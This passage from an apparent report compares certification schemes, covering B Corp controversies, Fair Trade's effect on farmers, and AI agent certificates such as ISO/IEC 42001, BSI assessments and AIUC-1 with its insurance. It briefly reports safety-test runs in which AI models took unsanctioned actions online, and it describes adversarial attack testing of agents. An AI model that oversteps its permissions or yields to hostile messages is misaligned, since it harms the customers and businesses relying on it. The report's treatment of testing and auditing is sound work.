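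Outsiders cannot easily track which companies lose certification or why. As of 2023 B Lab did not publish a list of companies that had lost their status, and it told the Los Angeles Times that nondisclosure agreements limited what it could say about any of them. The brewer BrewDog was certified in 2021 but was no longer certified by the end of 2022, after more than 60 former workers had complained of a toxic workplace and while B Lab was investigating. Nobody outside knows whether B Lab removed it or it left. In a University of Padua thesis, Nguyen counted at least 930 companies that were no longer certified by April 2019, but that figure combines companies that left, closed or failed. B Lab does remove some companies, and in July 2024 it withdrew the status of four agencies in the advertising group Havas after the group took on the oil company Shell as a client.

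### Members against members

Some of the harshest critics have been B Corps. In 2022, more than 30 B Corps and business groups signed an open letter against the certification of Nespresso, a coffee company owned by Nestlé. They accused Nespresso of an "abysmal track record on human rights" and B Lab of letting multinationals do the bare minimum. Nespresso said its certificate recognized its long-standing work on sustainability and with coffee farmers, according to the BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*.

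Dr. Bronner's, which had the highest score of any B Corp, announced in February 2025 that it was leaving. It wrote that certifying Nespresso, Unilever Australia and Nestlé Health Science had compromised the scheme. Scrumbles, a British pet-food brand, also left that year and called the certificate a marketing badge, Raconteur reported. B Lab responded to Dr. Bronner's by pointing to its upcoming standards, in a statement to CosmeticsDesign's *Dr. Bronner's drops B Corp certification after calling for reform* (2025).

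That reply answered only part of the objection. The new standards are stricter for big companies, but Dr. Bronner's did not want to share a logo with these particular companies at all. B Lab wants large companies to join because they have the most influence and because it thinks membership will improve them. Companies can also have a financial reason to join. In 2018, Danone negotiated a €2 billion credit line with a discount that depended on how much of its profit came from B Corp brands. A shopper who sees the logo on one brand learns little about the parent company, which can certify its best subsidiaries first.

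### Sama

The best-documented dispute concerns Sama, a California-based company that employs people in East Africa to label the data that developers use to train AI systems. It became a B Corp in 2020 with 98.5 points and did particularly well in the section on workers, according to Sama. In 2021 B Lab put it on a list of the best B Corps for workers. At the time Sama also moderated content for Facebook from an office in Nairobi, where staff watched videos of murder and child abuse to remove them.

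In February 2022 *Time* magazine reported that some of these moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Sama denied the allegations, citing its B Corp certificate and its place on the workers' list. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, complained to B Lab. An analyst there judged the complaints "credible, material and specific" and opened an initial review, which B Lab hoped to finish by mid-June, according to The Hill's *Corporate responsibility group reviewing Facebook contractor's worker treatment*. In December 2023 B Lab told the Los Angeles Times that it was waiting for a lawsuit to end before deciding whether it could investigate formally.

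Former moderators are suing Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, for $1.6 billion, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and psychological harm. The case still awaits judgment. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal held that Meta could face the claims in Kenya. The order described in allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (April 2026) only summons a Meta director for cross-examination, though the headline suggests a victory for the workers. The case was in court again in October, and the claims remain unproven, as Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) notes. Sama maintains that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

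Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 and renewed its certificate in July 2025 with a higher score, 118.4, according to TechArena's *Sama Achieves B Corp Recertification and Annual Impact Report* (2025). Without a verdict, nobody can say that the certificate was undeserved, but the case does expose a weakness in the complaints procedure. B Lab had a reasonable excuse for suspending its inquiry, because a court, unlike a non-profit, can compel witnesses. But buyers would especially want B Lab to investigate a company facing a serious lawsuit, and if the lawsuit suspends the inquiry, the company can keep using its certificate as evidence of good character for years. B Lab responded to the wider problem by refusing to certify any more content moderation companies. The new standards appear to lift that ban, since they open the scheme to every industry that isn't on the excluded list.

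### Do companies change after certification?

There is little evidence that certification improves companies' conduct. B Corps outscored ordinary businesses under the old system, but the pass mark was well above the median score, so the gap could be purely a selection effect. Sama's higher score in 2025 could reflect better conduct, the end of its content moderation work, or more practice at the questionnaire. Managers do credit the process with changing their companies. Mike Novy, president of the tequila brand 818, told the Los Angeles Times that it "guided us to become a better company", but he has a commercial interest in praising it because the logo appeals to his customers.

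A company can gain certifications while getting worse on an outside measure. Danone had promised to use 50% recycled material in its plastic packaging by 2025, but the share fell from 10.6% in 2019 to 10.3% in 2020, while the company was getting one subsidiary after another certified. One company's results over one year prove little, and Danone might have done worse without the scheme. Magali Delmas, who studies environmental certification at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected in 2023 that the scores were not tied to specific environmental targets. The new climate requirements partly address her objection, though only for larger companies.

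Researchers have mostly studied questions other than whether certification changes companies' conduct. A review by Blasi and Sedita, which Nguyen summarises, covered articles on B Corps from 2009 to 2019 and found three main topics: accountability and law, promotion, and finance. To test for an effect on conduct, a researcher would need to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones, using a measure that the companies don't report themselves, such as injury records or emissions.

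The old pass mark of 80 offered one way to test whether certification changes companies. Companies that scored 79 and 81 were probably similar when they applied, so a later difference in their injury rates would be some evidence of an effect. But a company that fell just short could revise its policies and try again, which would make the comparison less reliable, and researchers would need B Lab's private records of the companies that failed. The new standards have no score, so researchers will not be able to make this comparison for future applicants.

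## How Fair Trade certifies a supply chain, and what it did for farmers

Fair Trade certification covers a product's supply chain from the farmers who grow it to the brand that sells it, and for many crops it also sets a minimum price. Anyone who buys coffee as Fair Trade, for example, must pay the growers at least that minimum. A B Corp hopes its certificate will bring in business, but buyers don't have to pay it more than its rivals. Several economists have tried to measure whether the minimum price leaves growers better off.

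### Who runs the scheme

A church-based organisation created the first Fair Trade label in the Netherlands in 1988, in response to low coffee prices. It named the label Max Havelaar, after a fictional opponent of colonial exploitation. Groups in other countries copied it and in 1997 formed an umbrella body, according to *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022). That body is now Fairtrade International. "Fairtrade" refers to its system, and "Fair Trade" to the wider movement.

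Fairtrade International owns the standard and sets the minimum prices. It says that farmers and commercial partners both sit on the committee that decides prices. FLOCERT, a company in Bonn that has operated separately since 2004, certifies producers and traders and does the inspections itself. National organisations, such as the Fairtrade Foundation in Britain, license the mark to brands and promote it to shoppers.

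American shoppers may see a different mark because Fair Trade USA, which had been the national body, left the international system at the end of 2011, saying it wanted to reach millions more farmers and workers. In coffee, the international system admits only small farmers organised in cooperatives, and Fair Trade USA wanted to include plantations and independent farmers too. It kept the same price rules, according to *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015). Brands in the United States can now choose which organisation's standard to follow, so each organisation has a reason not to ask too much of them.

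### A sack of coffee

Suppose a cooperative of 400 farming families in Costa Rica wants to sell Fairtrade coffee. It applies to FLOCERT and pays a fee. An inspector from the region then visits to check that the members run the cooperative democratically, that its accounts are open, that it does not discriminate, and that it is cutting its use of certain pesticides and fertilisers. If the cooperative passes, FLOCERT issues a certificate, usually valid for a year according to Dragusanu and colleagues, and inspects again before renewal. Plantations must also let hired workers bargain collectively, pay them at least the regional minimum wage, and use no child or forced labour.

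The certificate lets the cooperative offer its coffee as Fairtrade, but does not oblige anyone to buy it. If the cooperative finds a Fairtrade buyer, the exporter and importer must also be certified. SOC 2 is looser about suppliers, since a vendor using the carve-out method can leave their controls out of its report.

The buyer pays the minimum price or the market price, whichever is higher, plus a sum called the Fairtrade Premium. The premium goes into a common fund, and the members decide democratically how to invest it. They might build a clinic, pay for scholarships or improve the water supply. One Costa Rican cooperative, Coope Llano Bonito, hired a full-time agricultural technician. Under a rule from 2011, at least five cents a pound must go towards the quality or productivity of the coffee.

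The importer then sells the sack to a brand, which roasts the beans and prints the mark on the packet. The brand pays the national organisation a licence fee to use the mark.

### The sum on one container

The minimum price for washed arabica, which makes up more than 80% of Fairtrade coffee, is $1.80 a pound. It will rise to $2.00 for contracts signed from 1 December 2026, according to Fairtrade International's *Price announcement for Fairtrade Coffee* (2026). The premium will stay at 20 cents because, Fairtrade International explained, raising only the minimum reduces the risk to demand and sales volumes. Daily Coffee News' *Fairtrade International Raises Price Minimums Again* (2026) reported that this is the second increase in less than four years. The increase followed a consultation with more than 600 producers, traders and others.

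Assume that a container holds 250 sacks of 150 pounds each, or 37,500 pounds. At the new minimum the cooperative would receive the following.

| Market price per pound | Ordinary sale | Fairtrade sale with premium | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $56,250 | $82,500 | $26,250 |
| $2.00 | $75,000 | $82,500 | $7,500 |
| $2.66 | $99,750 | $107,250 | $7,500 |

When the market price is $1.50, the minimum price accounts for $18,750 of the gain and the premium for $7,500. The bottom row is closer to recent conditions. The International Coffee Organization's *Coffee Market Report* (2026) gives a composite price of about $2.66 for April, and that average includes robusta, which is cheaper than arabica. At such prices the minimum makes no difference, and the premium adds about 7.5% to the value of the container. Organic coffee would earn a further $15,000.

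These are prices at the port of export, and they have to cover milling, transport and the cooperative's costs. De Janvry and colleagues estimated from a household survey that Guatemalan growers received about 38 cents of each dollar of sales.

The brand pays the licence fee separately, and none of it goes directly to the cooperative. Assuming the brand sold the roasted coffee to supermarkets for $400,000 and the fee was 1.5%, it would pay the national organisation $6,000.

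### Who pays whom

A software vendor recovers what it spends on SOC 2 only if the report wins it customers. Fairtrade's rules direct part of what the buyer pays to the producers, who have to change their practices. The equivalent for the retailer's AI customer-service agent would be a fixed surcharge that the retailer pays on every conversation, which the vendor could spend on testing.

The cooperative still pays for its audits, so Fairtrade also follows the client-pays model. But the cooperative can't choose a more lenient auditor, because FLOCERT is the only route to the international mark. According to De Janvry and colleagues, though, the certifiers in each country earned a fee for every certification, so they had a reason to certify as many producers as possible.

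They found little evidence of improper certification, however. Buyers paid almost exactly what the price rules required. Symbol-substance decoupling was therefore rare, at least for prices, but the farmers still gained very little.

### How newcomers compete the gain away

Suppose brands want 20 containers of Fairtrade coffee a year, and the market price is above the minimum, so selling a container as Fairtrade adds only the $7,500 premium. De Janvry and colleagues put the cost of certification at 3 cents a pound, or $1,125 a container. A cooperative pays this on all the coffee it certifies, whether or not that coffee sells as Fairtrade.

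If cooperatives certify 50 containers, they earn $150,000 in premiums, spend $56,250 on certification and keep $93,750. This attracts other cooperatives, and the certifier has no rule for turning away qualified applicants when there is already enough coffee. Brands still want only 20 containers, so total premiums stay at $150,000. Once cooperatives have certified about 133 containers, they spend all of that on certification. Growers as a group are then no better off, even though every cooperative meets the criteria and every buyer pays the full premium.

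Here the mark loses its value without any lax auditor, even though every holder has earned it.

De Janvry and colleagues express the argument as a formula for the gain on each pound that a cooperative certifies:

gain = *s* × (premium + any amount by which the minimum exceeds the market price) − *c*

Here *s* is the share of certified coffee that sells as Fairtrade and *c* is the cost of certification per pound. While the expected gain is positive, more cooperatives join and *s* falls. When the minimum price has no effect, entry should stop once *s* times the premium equals *c*. With a premium of 10 cents and a cost of 3 cents, *s* should settle at 30%, close to the researchers' estimate of 31.6% from actual sales. Doubling the premium to today's 20 cents would cut the share to 15% if costs stayed the same, and growers would still have no net gain.

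Their data came from a Central American association of about 100 cooperatives, covering 11,602 deliveries and 3,764 export sales between 1997 and 2009. All the association's coffee qualified as Fairtrade, but it managed to sell only 13% to 28% that way. It sometimes sold part of a delivery as Fairtrade and the rest as ordinary coffee, so the researchers could compare prices for identical beans.

Fairtrade had the most potential to help in the coffee crisis of 2001 to 2003, when its price was about 60 cents above the market price of 61 cents, but the association could sell so little at the Fairtrade price that its effective gain averaged 10.4 cents for each pound certified. Over the whole period, the gain after certification costs was 2.5 cents a pound. From 2005 to 2009, when market prices were higher, the cooperatives lost 1.2 cents a pound. The average gain would have been worth about $53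 a year to the median Guatemalan grower if the cooperative had passed on all of it, and about $20 if it had passed on the usual 38%. A typical grower's household consumed about $3,500 worth of goods a year.

The association's average price was 115.0 cents. It would have been 110.7 cents without Fairtrade and 135.4 cents if all the coffee had sold on Fairtrade terms. The scheme also did little to steady prices, though selling all the coffee as Fairtrade would have cut the variation by more than half.

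Cooperatives may have accepted losses in ordinary years to have some access to the minimum price in the next crisis. Some in Guatemala cancelled their certificates after 2006, when coffee prices were higher, and all of them gave the cost as their main reason.

De Janvry and colleagues conclude that most of the consumers' extra payment went to certifiers. This was not necessarily profit, because inspections cost money. The researchers' estimate of the certification cost is less solid than their price figures, because they inferred it from the size and facilities of the cooperatives. Even if certification had cost nothing, the average gain would have been only 4.4 cents a pound.

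One remedy would be to admit fewer producers. De Janvry and colleagues point out that this would exclude many poor growers who deserve help as much as those admitted. Making certificates scarce would also give growers a reason to pay bribes for them.

### Costa Rica's mills

Dragusanu and colleagues studied all 329 coffee mills in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014. They first had to account for which mills chose certification. Managers of four certified cooperatives told them that producers often turned to Fairtrade because they were having trouble selling their coffee, so simply comparing certified with uncertified mills would make the scheme look worse than it was.

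They compared each mill with itself over time and allowed for whatever affected all mills in a given year. They also used the fact that a Fairtrade certificate is worth much more when the world price falls below the minimum, which happened in nine of the 16 years. No Costa Rican mill controls the world price, so if certified mills do better in exactly those years, the certificate is the likely cause. No comparable outside factor changes the value of a B Corp certificate, which is one reason its effects are harder to isolate.

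Certified mills got higher export prices when the minimum applied, but on average they gained only about 0.11 cents for every cent by which the Fairtrade price exceeded the market price. This suggests that they sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as Fairtrade, though errors in the data could make the true figure higher. When the minimum applied, they also took in about 34% more coffee from farmers than uncertified mills and were less likely to close.

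To see who benefited, the researchers linked the mills to household surveys from 2001 to 2009. They estimated how incomes changed when the certified share of an area's coffee exports rose from zero to the average.

| Group | Share of coffee workforce | Change in income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners | 33% | +2.2% |
| Unskilled workers, such as pickers | 61% | No detectable effect |
| Intermediaries, who transport, store and sell coffee | 6% | −2.6% |

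Intermediaries earned about 40% more than farm owners, and Fairtrade narrowed that gap, partly because cooperatives took over some of the intermediaries' work. This accounted for only about a tenth of the farm owners' gain, and most of the rest came from the minimum price. Although Costa Rican cooperatives commonly spend their premiums on schools and scholarships, Dragusanu and colleagues found no increase in school enrolment. Among intermediaries' children, high-school enrolment fell by 7.3 percentage points.

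The two studies' findings are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both found that certified producers got only a small part of the promised price advantage, roughly a ninth in Costa Rica and a sixth in the association during the coffee crisis. The income gain in Costa Rica comes from years that included the crisis, when the minimum price mattered most. Fairtrade gave farmers some protection against low prices, but much less than it promised. Neither study tested whether farmers gained over the longer run from steadier buyers or easier credit, which supporters also count as benefits.

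### Other crops and countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Effects of certification schemes for agricultural production on socio-economic outcomes* (Oya, Schaefer and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed 43 quantitative studies of 12 farm certification schemes in poorer countries. Fairtrade was the most studied scheme. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and many had a high risk of bias.

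| Outcome for certified farms | Difference from uncertified | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Price received | +14% | 4% to 24% |
| Income from the certified crop | +11% | 2% to 20% |
| Total household income | +6%, not significant | −3% to 16% |
| Wages of hired workers | −13% | −22% to −3% |

These percentages are converted from a common statistical scale, so they show which effects are larger but should not be read as literal changes. Household income rises less than crop income, partly because families have other sources of income. If a family gets half its income from coffee and its coffee income rises by 11%, its total income rises by only 5.5%, which a small study may not detect. Some of the premium money may also be diverted. In *Effectiveness of agricultural certification schemes for improving socio-economic outcomes* (2017), a summary of the same review, Oya and colleagues describe cases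 in which local elites or managers captured the benefits.

Newer evidence sounds more favourable but does less to isolate cause and effect. Fairtrade International commissioned two outside researchers to review 122 studies and published the results in its *Fairtrade Evidence Mapping Report 2025*. It announced in *New analysis of more than 120 studies confirms Fairtrade's positive economic, social and environmental effect* that almost 90% of the studies on longer-term economic gains had found at least some positive contribution. That figure counts weak studies the same as strong ones, and according to the review itself, few of the studies from 2021 to 2024 could establish causes.

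Fairtrade also commissioned a study of certified cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire, which projected that 24% would earn more than a living income, up from 7% two years earlier, according to Fairtrade's *Living Incomes in Reach for More Cocoa Farmers in Côte d’Ivoire* (2025). The projection is based on a higher farmgate price, which the Ivorian government sets for both certified and uncertified farmers, so most of the improvement might have happened without certification.

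### Why hired workers gain little

Pickers and labourers are usually poorer than the farmers who employ them, and the scheme's money does not reach them automatically. The minimum price goes to the cooperative and then to its members, who also decide how to use the premium. The pickers they employ have no vote. A farmer could use some of the extra money to raise wages, but he has no commercial reason to if other pickers will work for the going rate. Dragusanu and colleagues cite a study of 51 farms in Oaxaca, Mexico, in which Fair Trade farmers received 130% more for their coffee but paid their workers only 7% more.

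Labour standards could close the gap if somebody enforced them. For *Effects Of Fairtrade On The Livelihoods Of Poor Rural Workers* (2019), Meemken, Sellare and colleagues surveyed 50 cocoa cooperatives in Côte d'Ivoire, half of them certified, and interviewed 500 farmers, 250 cooperative employees and 250 farm labourers. Certification benefited the cooperatives' employees, whose conditions Fairtrade regularly monitors. The researchers found no effect on the livelihoods of the farm labourers, even though the farmers who hired them gained. "It doesn't work without monitoring", Meemken said in a statement from the University of Göttingen. She attributed the difference to inspection, because checking wages on thousands of small farms is costly and so rarely happens.

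In the Costa Rican example, an inspector can examine the cooperative's books and interview its staff in a few days. But if she visited four farms a day, checking all 400 would take her 100 working days, nearly the whole harvest from December to April.

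## The case for certificates demanded by business buyers and insurers

A business buying an AI agent can refuse to sign the contract without an inspection, whereas coffee pickers have no way to insist that an inspector check their wages. The people who sell certification for AI agents base their case on this buying power. They expect companies to avoid agents they cannot vet, sellers to pay for certification to avoid losing sales, and insurers to offer better terms to certified sellers. SOC 2 spread in roughly this way, without a law requiring it.

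### Why a buyer would ask

The retailer could be held liable for what its customer-service agent tells customers. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, and held the airline responsible for the information on its own website, according to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The retailer may not be able to recover such losses from its supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at 12 months of the customer's fees, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A retailer that pays $3,000 a month under such terms could recover at most $36,000, even if a leak of addresses cost it $1 million.

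The retailer's staff are also badly placed to judge an agent before buying it. Rune Kvist makes this argument most fully. He was an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and in 2025 he launched the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that corporate risk managers have to make yes-or-no decisions on AI without enough data to be confident. An outsider who sees failures at many companies can judge the risk better than any one company's security chief.

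Buyers' doubts make it harder for vendors to sell AI tools. AIUC told Insurance Journal (2025) that enterprises feel pressure to adopt AI but hesitate because they don't know which tools to trust or who will be responsible if one fails. If 50 cautious retailers each send the software vendor their own security questions, the vendor has to answer 50 lists to win their business. One audit could replace most of that work, as one SAS 70 report did for the payroll processor with 300 customers.

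Kvist compares his scheme to SOC 2 and to car safety, where independent bodies run the crash tests. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing", he told Goldman (2025) in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* He considers top-down regulation hard to get right, and he doesn't want to leave safety to the developers, since some are already walking back their voluntary commitments. He thinks insurance gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk and can keep pace with the technology.

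The evidence that buyers already insist on certificates is weaker than the argument that they should. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells AI assessments, cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). But managers can say this without requiring a certificate when they buy. The security chiefs who have joined AIUC's consortium, which helps to shape its standard, are better evidence. They numbered more than 60 in February 2026, according to Schellman (2026), an audit firm that works with AIUC, and more than 250 in a later count. They can block a purchase, though joining the consortium does not commit them to doing so.

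### ISO/IEC 42001

The most conventional certificate a buyer can ask for is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's management system for AI, as ISO 27001 does for information security. Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI can apply, so the retailer and the developer of its language model could each hold one.

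The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, put someone in charge, and keep checking that its procedures work. The organisation decides for itself how much risk it will accept, within the law.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. If the retailer applied, the auditor would first read its documents, such as its risk assessment for the customer-service agent and its rule on who approves a new model version. She would then check whether staff follow them. She might pick three model updates from the past year, ask for the approvals, and interview the person who reads customers' complaints. The certificate lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year to keep it valid.

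Accreditation is stronger here than in SOC 2. National bodies such as ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands approve the certifiers. BSI has approval from all three, and Schellman was the first certifier that ANAB approved for this standard. The applicant still chooses and pays its certifier, and can go to a competitor.

Both developers and deployers of AI hold the certificate. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, two months after Amazon's cloud business announced one for several of its AI services. The accounting firm KPMG has one for its use of AI, and so does Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to auditors. Most public evidence on uptake consists of announcements like these, which don't show how common the certificate is. BSI found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme, so many companies would have to start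 from nothing.

Like any management-system certificate, ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures, not how its products behave. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. That does not mean Anthropic broke the standard, because a developer can follow good procedures for finding such behaviour and still find it.

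### BSI's tests of finished products

BSI introduced three new assessments on 14 October 2026, two of which could apply to the retailer. The AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models tests a finished application, including the company's own data, instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying model. The tests can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, whether the language is toxic, and how good the summaries are.

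In the retailer's case, BSI might ask the agent several hundred questions about returns and compare its answers with the retailer's actual policy. That would expose an agent that promises refunds after 60 days when the policy allows 30. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 leave out this kind of evidence. But the measures BSI lists concern what an agent writes, and the retailer's agent also takes actions such as opening customer records and paying out money. An agent could answer every question correctly and still pay a fraudster $190 five times.

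BSI's AI Risk Management Assessment looks at how a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular product. It draws on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and on ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk. A company that passes gets a certificate, a technical report and permission to use the BSI Mark of Trust. The performance test leads only to an evaluation that lists strengths and areas for improvement. A retailer that wants a logo for its website would therefore get it for managing risk well, but shoppers could easily take it as proof that the agent gives good answers.

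With its ISO/IEC 42001 service included, BSI can now examine a company's procedures, how the company handles one product's risks, and the answers that product gives. This is close to the joint certificates the Certification Working Group wanted, but a customer buys each part separately and can leave out any part it expects to fail.

BSI's remaining scheme covers biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act can require an outside assessment of these systems. The scheme is a pilot because BSI does not yet have the official designation it needs to issue the legal certificate.

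### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is AIUC's attempt to do for AI agents what SOC 2 does for data security, with a fixed list of requirements and direct tests of the agent. The requirements fall into six domains, and their number changes because AIUC has revised the standard every quarter since launching it in 2025. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) noted in March that AIUC had just merged two of the 51, and LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 in the January 2026 version.

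| Domain | Examples of what AIUC-1 asks for | A failure it might prevent at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Protection against leaks and unauthorised access | The agent gives a stranger a customer's address |
| Security | Defences against hostile messages | A stranger talks the agent out of its instructions |
| Safety | Outside testing, and human review of harmful output | The agent insults or threatens a customer |
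| Reliability | Tests for invented answers and unauthorised use of tools | The agent invents a returns policy |
| Accountability | Named owners, logs, plans for failures, checks on suppliers | Nobody can work out why the agent paid a refund |
| Society | Guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse | A user gets the agent to write malicious code |

If the software vendor that supplies the retailer wants the certificate, it chooses which agent to submit and hires an AIUC-approved audit firm. The auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, as well as the vendor's policies. AIUC then runs the technical tests itself, using thousands of prompts that imitate attacks and known failures of real AI systems. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, AI runs these tests and analyses the results, and people make the final check. If the vendor passes, AIUC issues the certificate,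 retests the agent at least every three months and requires a new audit after a year.

A vendor that already has AI governance in place may finish certification in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. A first SOC 2 Type II report takes much longer.

AIUC-1 closes the gap that let vendor B get a clean SOC 2 report without attacking its own agent. AIUC writes the list of controls and sends the hostile messages itself, so vendor B can't leave them out. The quarterly tests also shorten the time a certificate can be out of date after the agent changes. If the developer replaces the model a week after a test, the next test should come within about 12 weeks, whereas under an annual audit the change might go unexamined for almost a year.

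The vendor still has considerable freedom over scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows to include, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. A vendor could get a certificate for an agent that only answers questions, then sell the retailer another that issues refunds. Zeltser also warns that vendors can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains with documents alone. He advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to see the results of the latest quarterly test.

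The number of tests varies too. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, went through more than 5,000 simulations, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 for aIQ Capture, a platform it developed. The smaller number doesn't necessarily mean the examination was easier, because an agent that talks to the public can fail in more ways than one that KPMG controls.

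ElevenLabs also shows that a platform's certificate may establish little about a deployer. Its customers run more than three million voice agents, using their own instructions and data connections. If the retailer built its agent on the platform and gave the agent access to every customer record, the fault would be the retailer's, and no test of ElevenLabs' product would have caught it.

### Who accepts it, and who holds it

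Two established bodies have publicly associated themselves with AIUC-1. One is the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that runs the STAR Registry, a public list on which cloud and AI companies document their security controls. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that listed companies could add an AIUC-1 mark. The retailer can look up a vendor there without signing a confidentiality agreement, which reading a SOC 2 report usually requires. The Alliance helped develop AIUC-1, so it is not a neutral judge of the standard.

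In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering what the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, so a vendor could answer questions about its data security and its agent together (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, the Journal of Accountancy reports. The partnership makes AIUC-1 more likely to become routine, since thousands of accounting firms already sell SOC 2 reports and would welcome another service to sell alongside them.

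The certificate still seems to be a way for companies to stand out. Fieldguide (2026) announced that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn one, and KPMG that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms. Bramwell (2026) reported in November, in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, that the software company BlackLine had announced it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified. Companies do not usually advertise being first to meet a requirement that all their customers impose. These sellers may be preparing for future demand, which Zeltser suggests could be sensible for early adopters, or they may value the certificate because few rivals have it. The second motive weakens as more companies are certified, as happened with eBay's badge for sellers. Konrad (2025) reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* that start-up founders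 had mixed reactions to the idea when AIUC launched.

### The insurance

The biggest difference between AIUC's scheme and SOC 2 is that AIUC also offers insurance for when a certified agent fails. Vendors and their customers can get liability cover, with its price and availability tied to the audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). The policies cover up to $50 million in losses.

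In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company with such a policy. It covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving a caller wrong information. TBPN Digest also lists data leaks and unauthorised advice among the risks covered, and describes how a company names the three to five risks that worry it most and buys cover for those.

Insurance discounts could help keep careful firms in a market where lax audits have lowered the certificate's value. In the earlier example of two firms, the careful one gave up its $50,000 audit when the certificate's value fell to $30,000. Suppose an insurer now cuts a certified firm's premium by $40,000 a year. The certificate is then worth $70,000 to the careful firm, which nets $20,000 after paying for its audit and stays. But the careless firm, whose lax audit costs $20,000, would get the same discount and net $50,000.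 The discount rewards care only if the insurer can tell a strict audit from a lax one.

Cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their clients more secure, according to a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS cites. CSIS says this was largely because insurers could not see inside the companies they covered. AIUC's supporters could reply that its tests give insurers that view. Many general insurers are asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which should send more companies to specialists like AIUC. AIUC has warned in a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in policies that were not designed to cover them. Rosanes notes that some in the industry think such warnings are overstated and point to AIUC's interest in selling specialist cover.

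### One company in several roles

AIUC holds more of the roles in its scheme than the owners of comparable schemes do in theirs.

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC, with a consortium |
| Gathers the evidence | The certifier | An accounting firm | An approved audit firm |
| Tests the agent directly | Nobody | Nobody, unless the client lists it as a control | AIUC |
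| Grants the certificate or signs the opinion | The certifier | The same accounting firm | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | National accreditation bodies | State boards, with peer review | AIUC |
| Sells insurance on the result | Nobody | Nobody | AIUC, with insurers |

Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more when more companies hold the certificate and buy insurance, and it alone decides who passes. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and inflated many of those ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. By contrast, B Lab handed inspections and decisions to outside auditors in 2026.

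One advantage of combining the roles is that a vendor seeking AIUC-1 cannot look for a lenient tester, because AIUC does all the testing. A company seeking a SOC 2 report can look for a lenient accountant. Vendors seeking AIUC-1 still choose their audit firms, which compete for repeat business, but AIUC supervises these firms to some extent. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, had to audit the customer-service platform Cresta under AIUC's observation before it won full approval.

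AIUC already acts at times like a partner of the companies it certifies. In Fieldguide's announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani called Fieldguide "a category leader for AI safety". Fieldguide's software also supports AIUC-1 audits, so AIUC benefits if auditors adopt it. The January 2026 revision of the standard introduced controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, and a voice company became the first insured certificate holder the next month. The timing doesn't prove anything improper, since it makes sense to add such controls before certifying a voice company, but nobody outside AIUC can check whether the new controls were strict enough.

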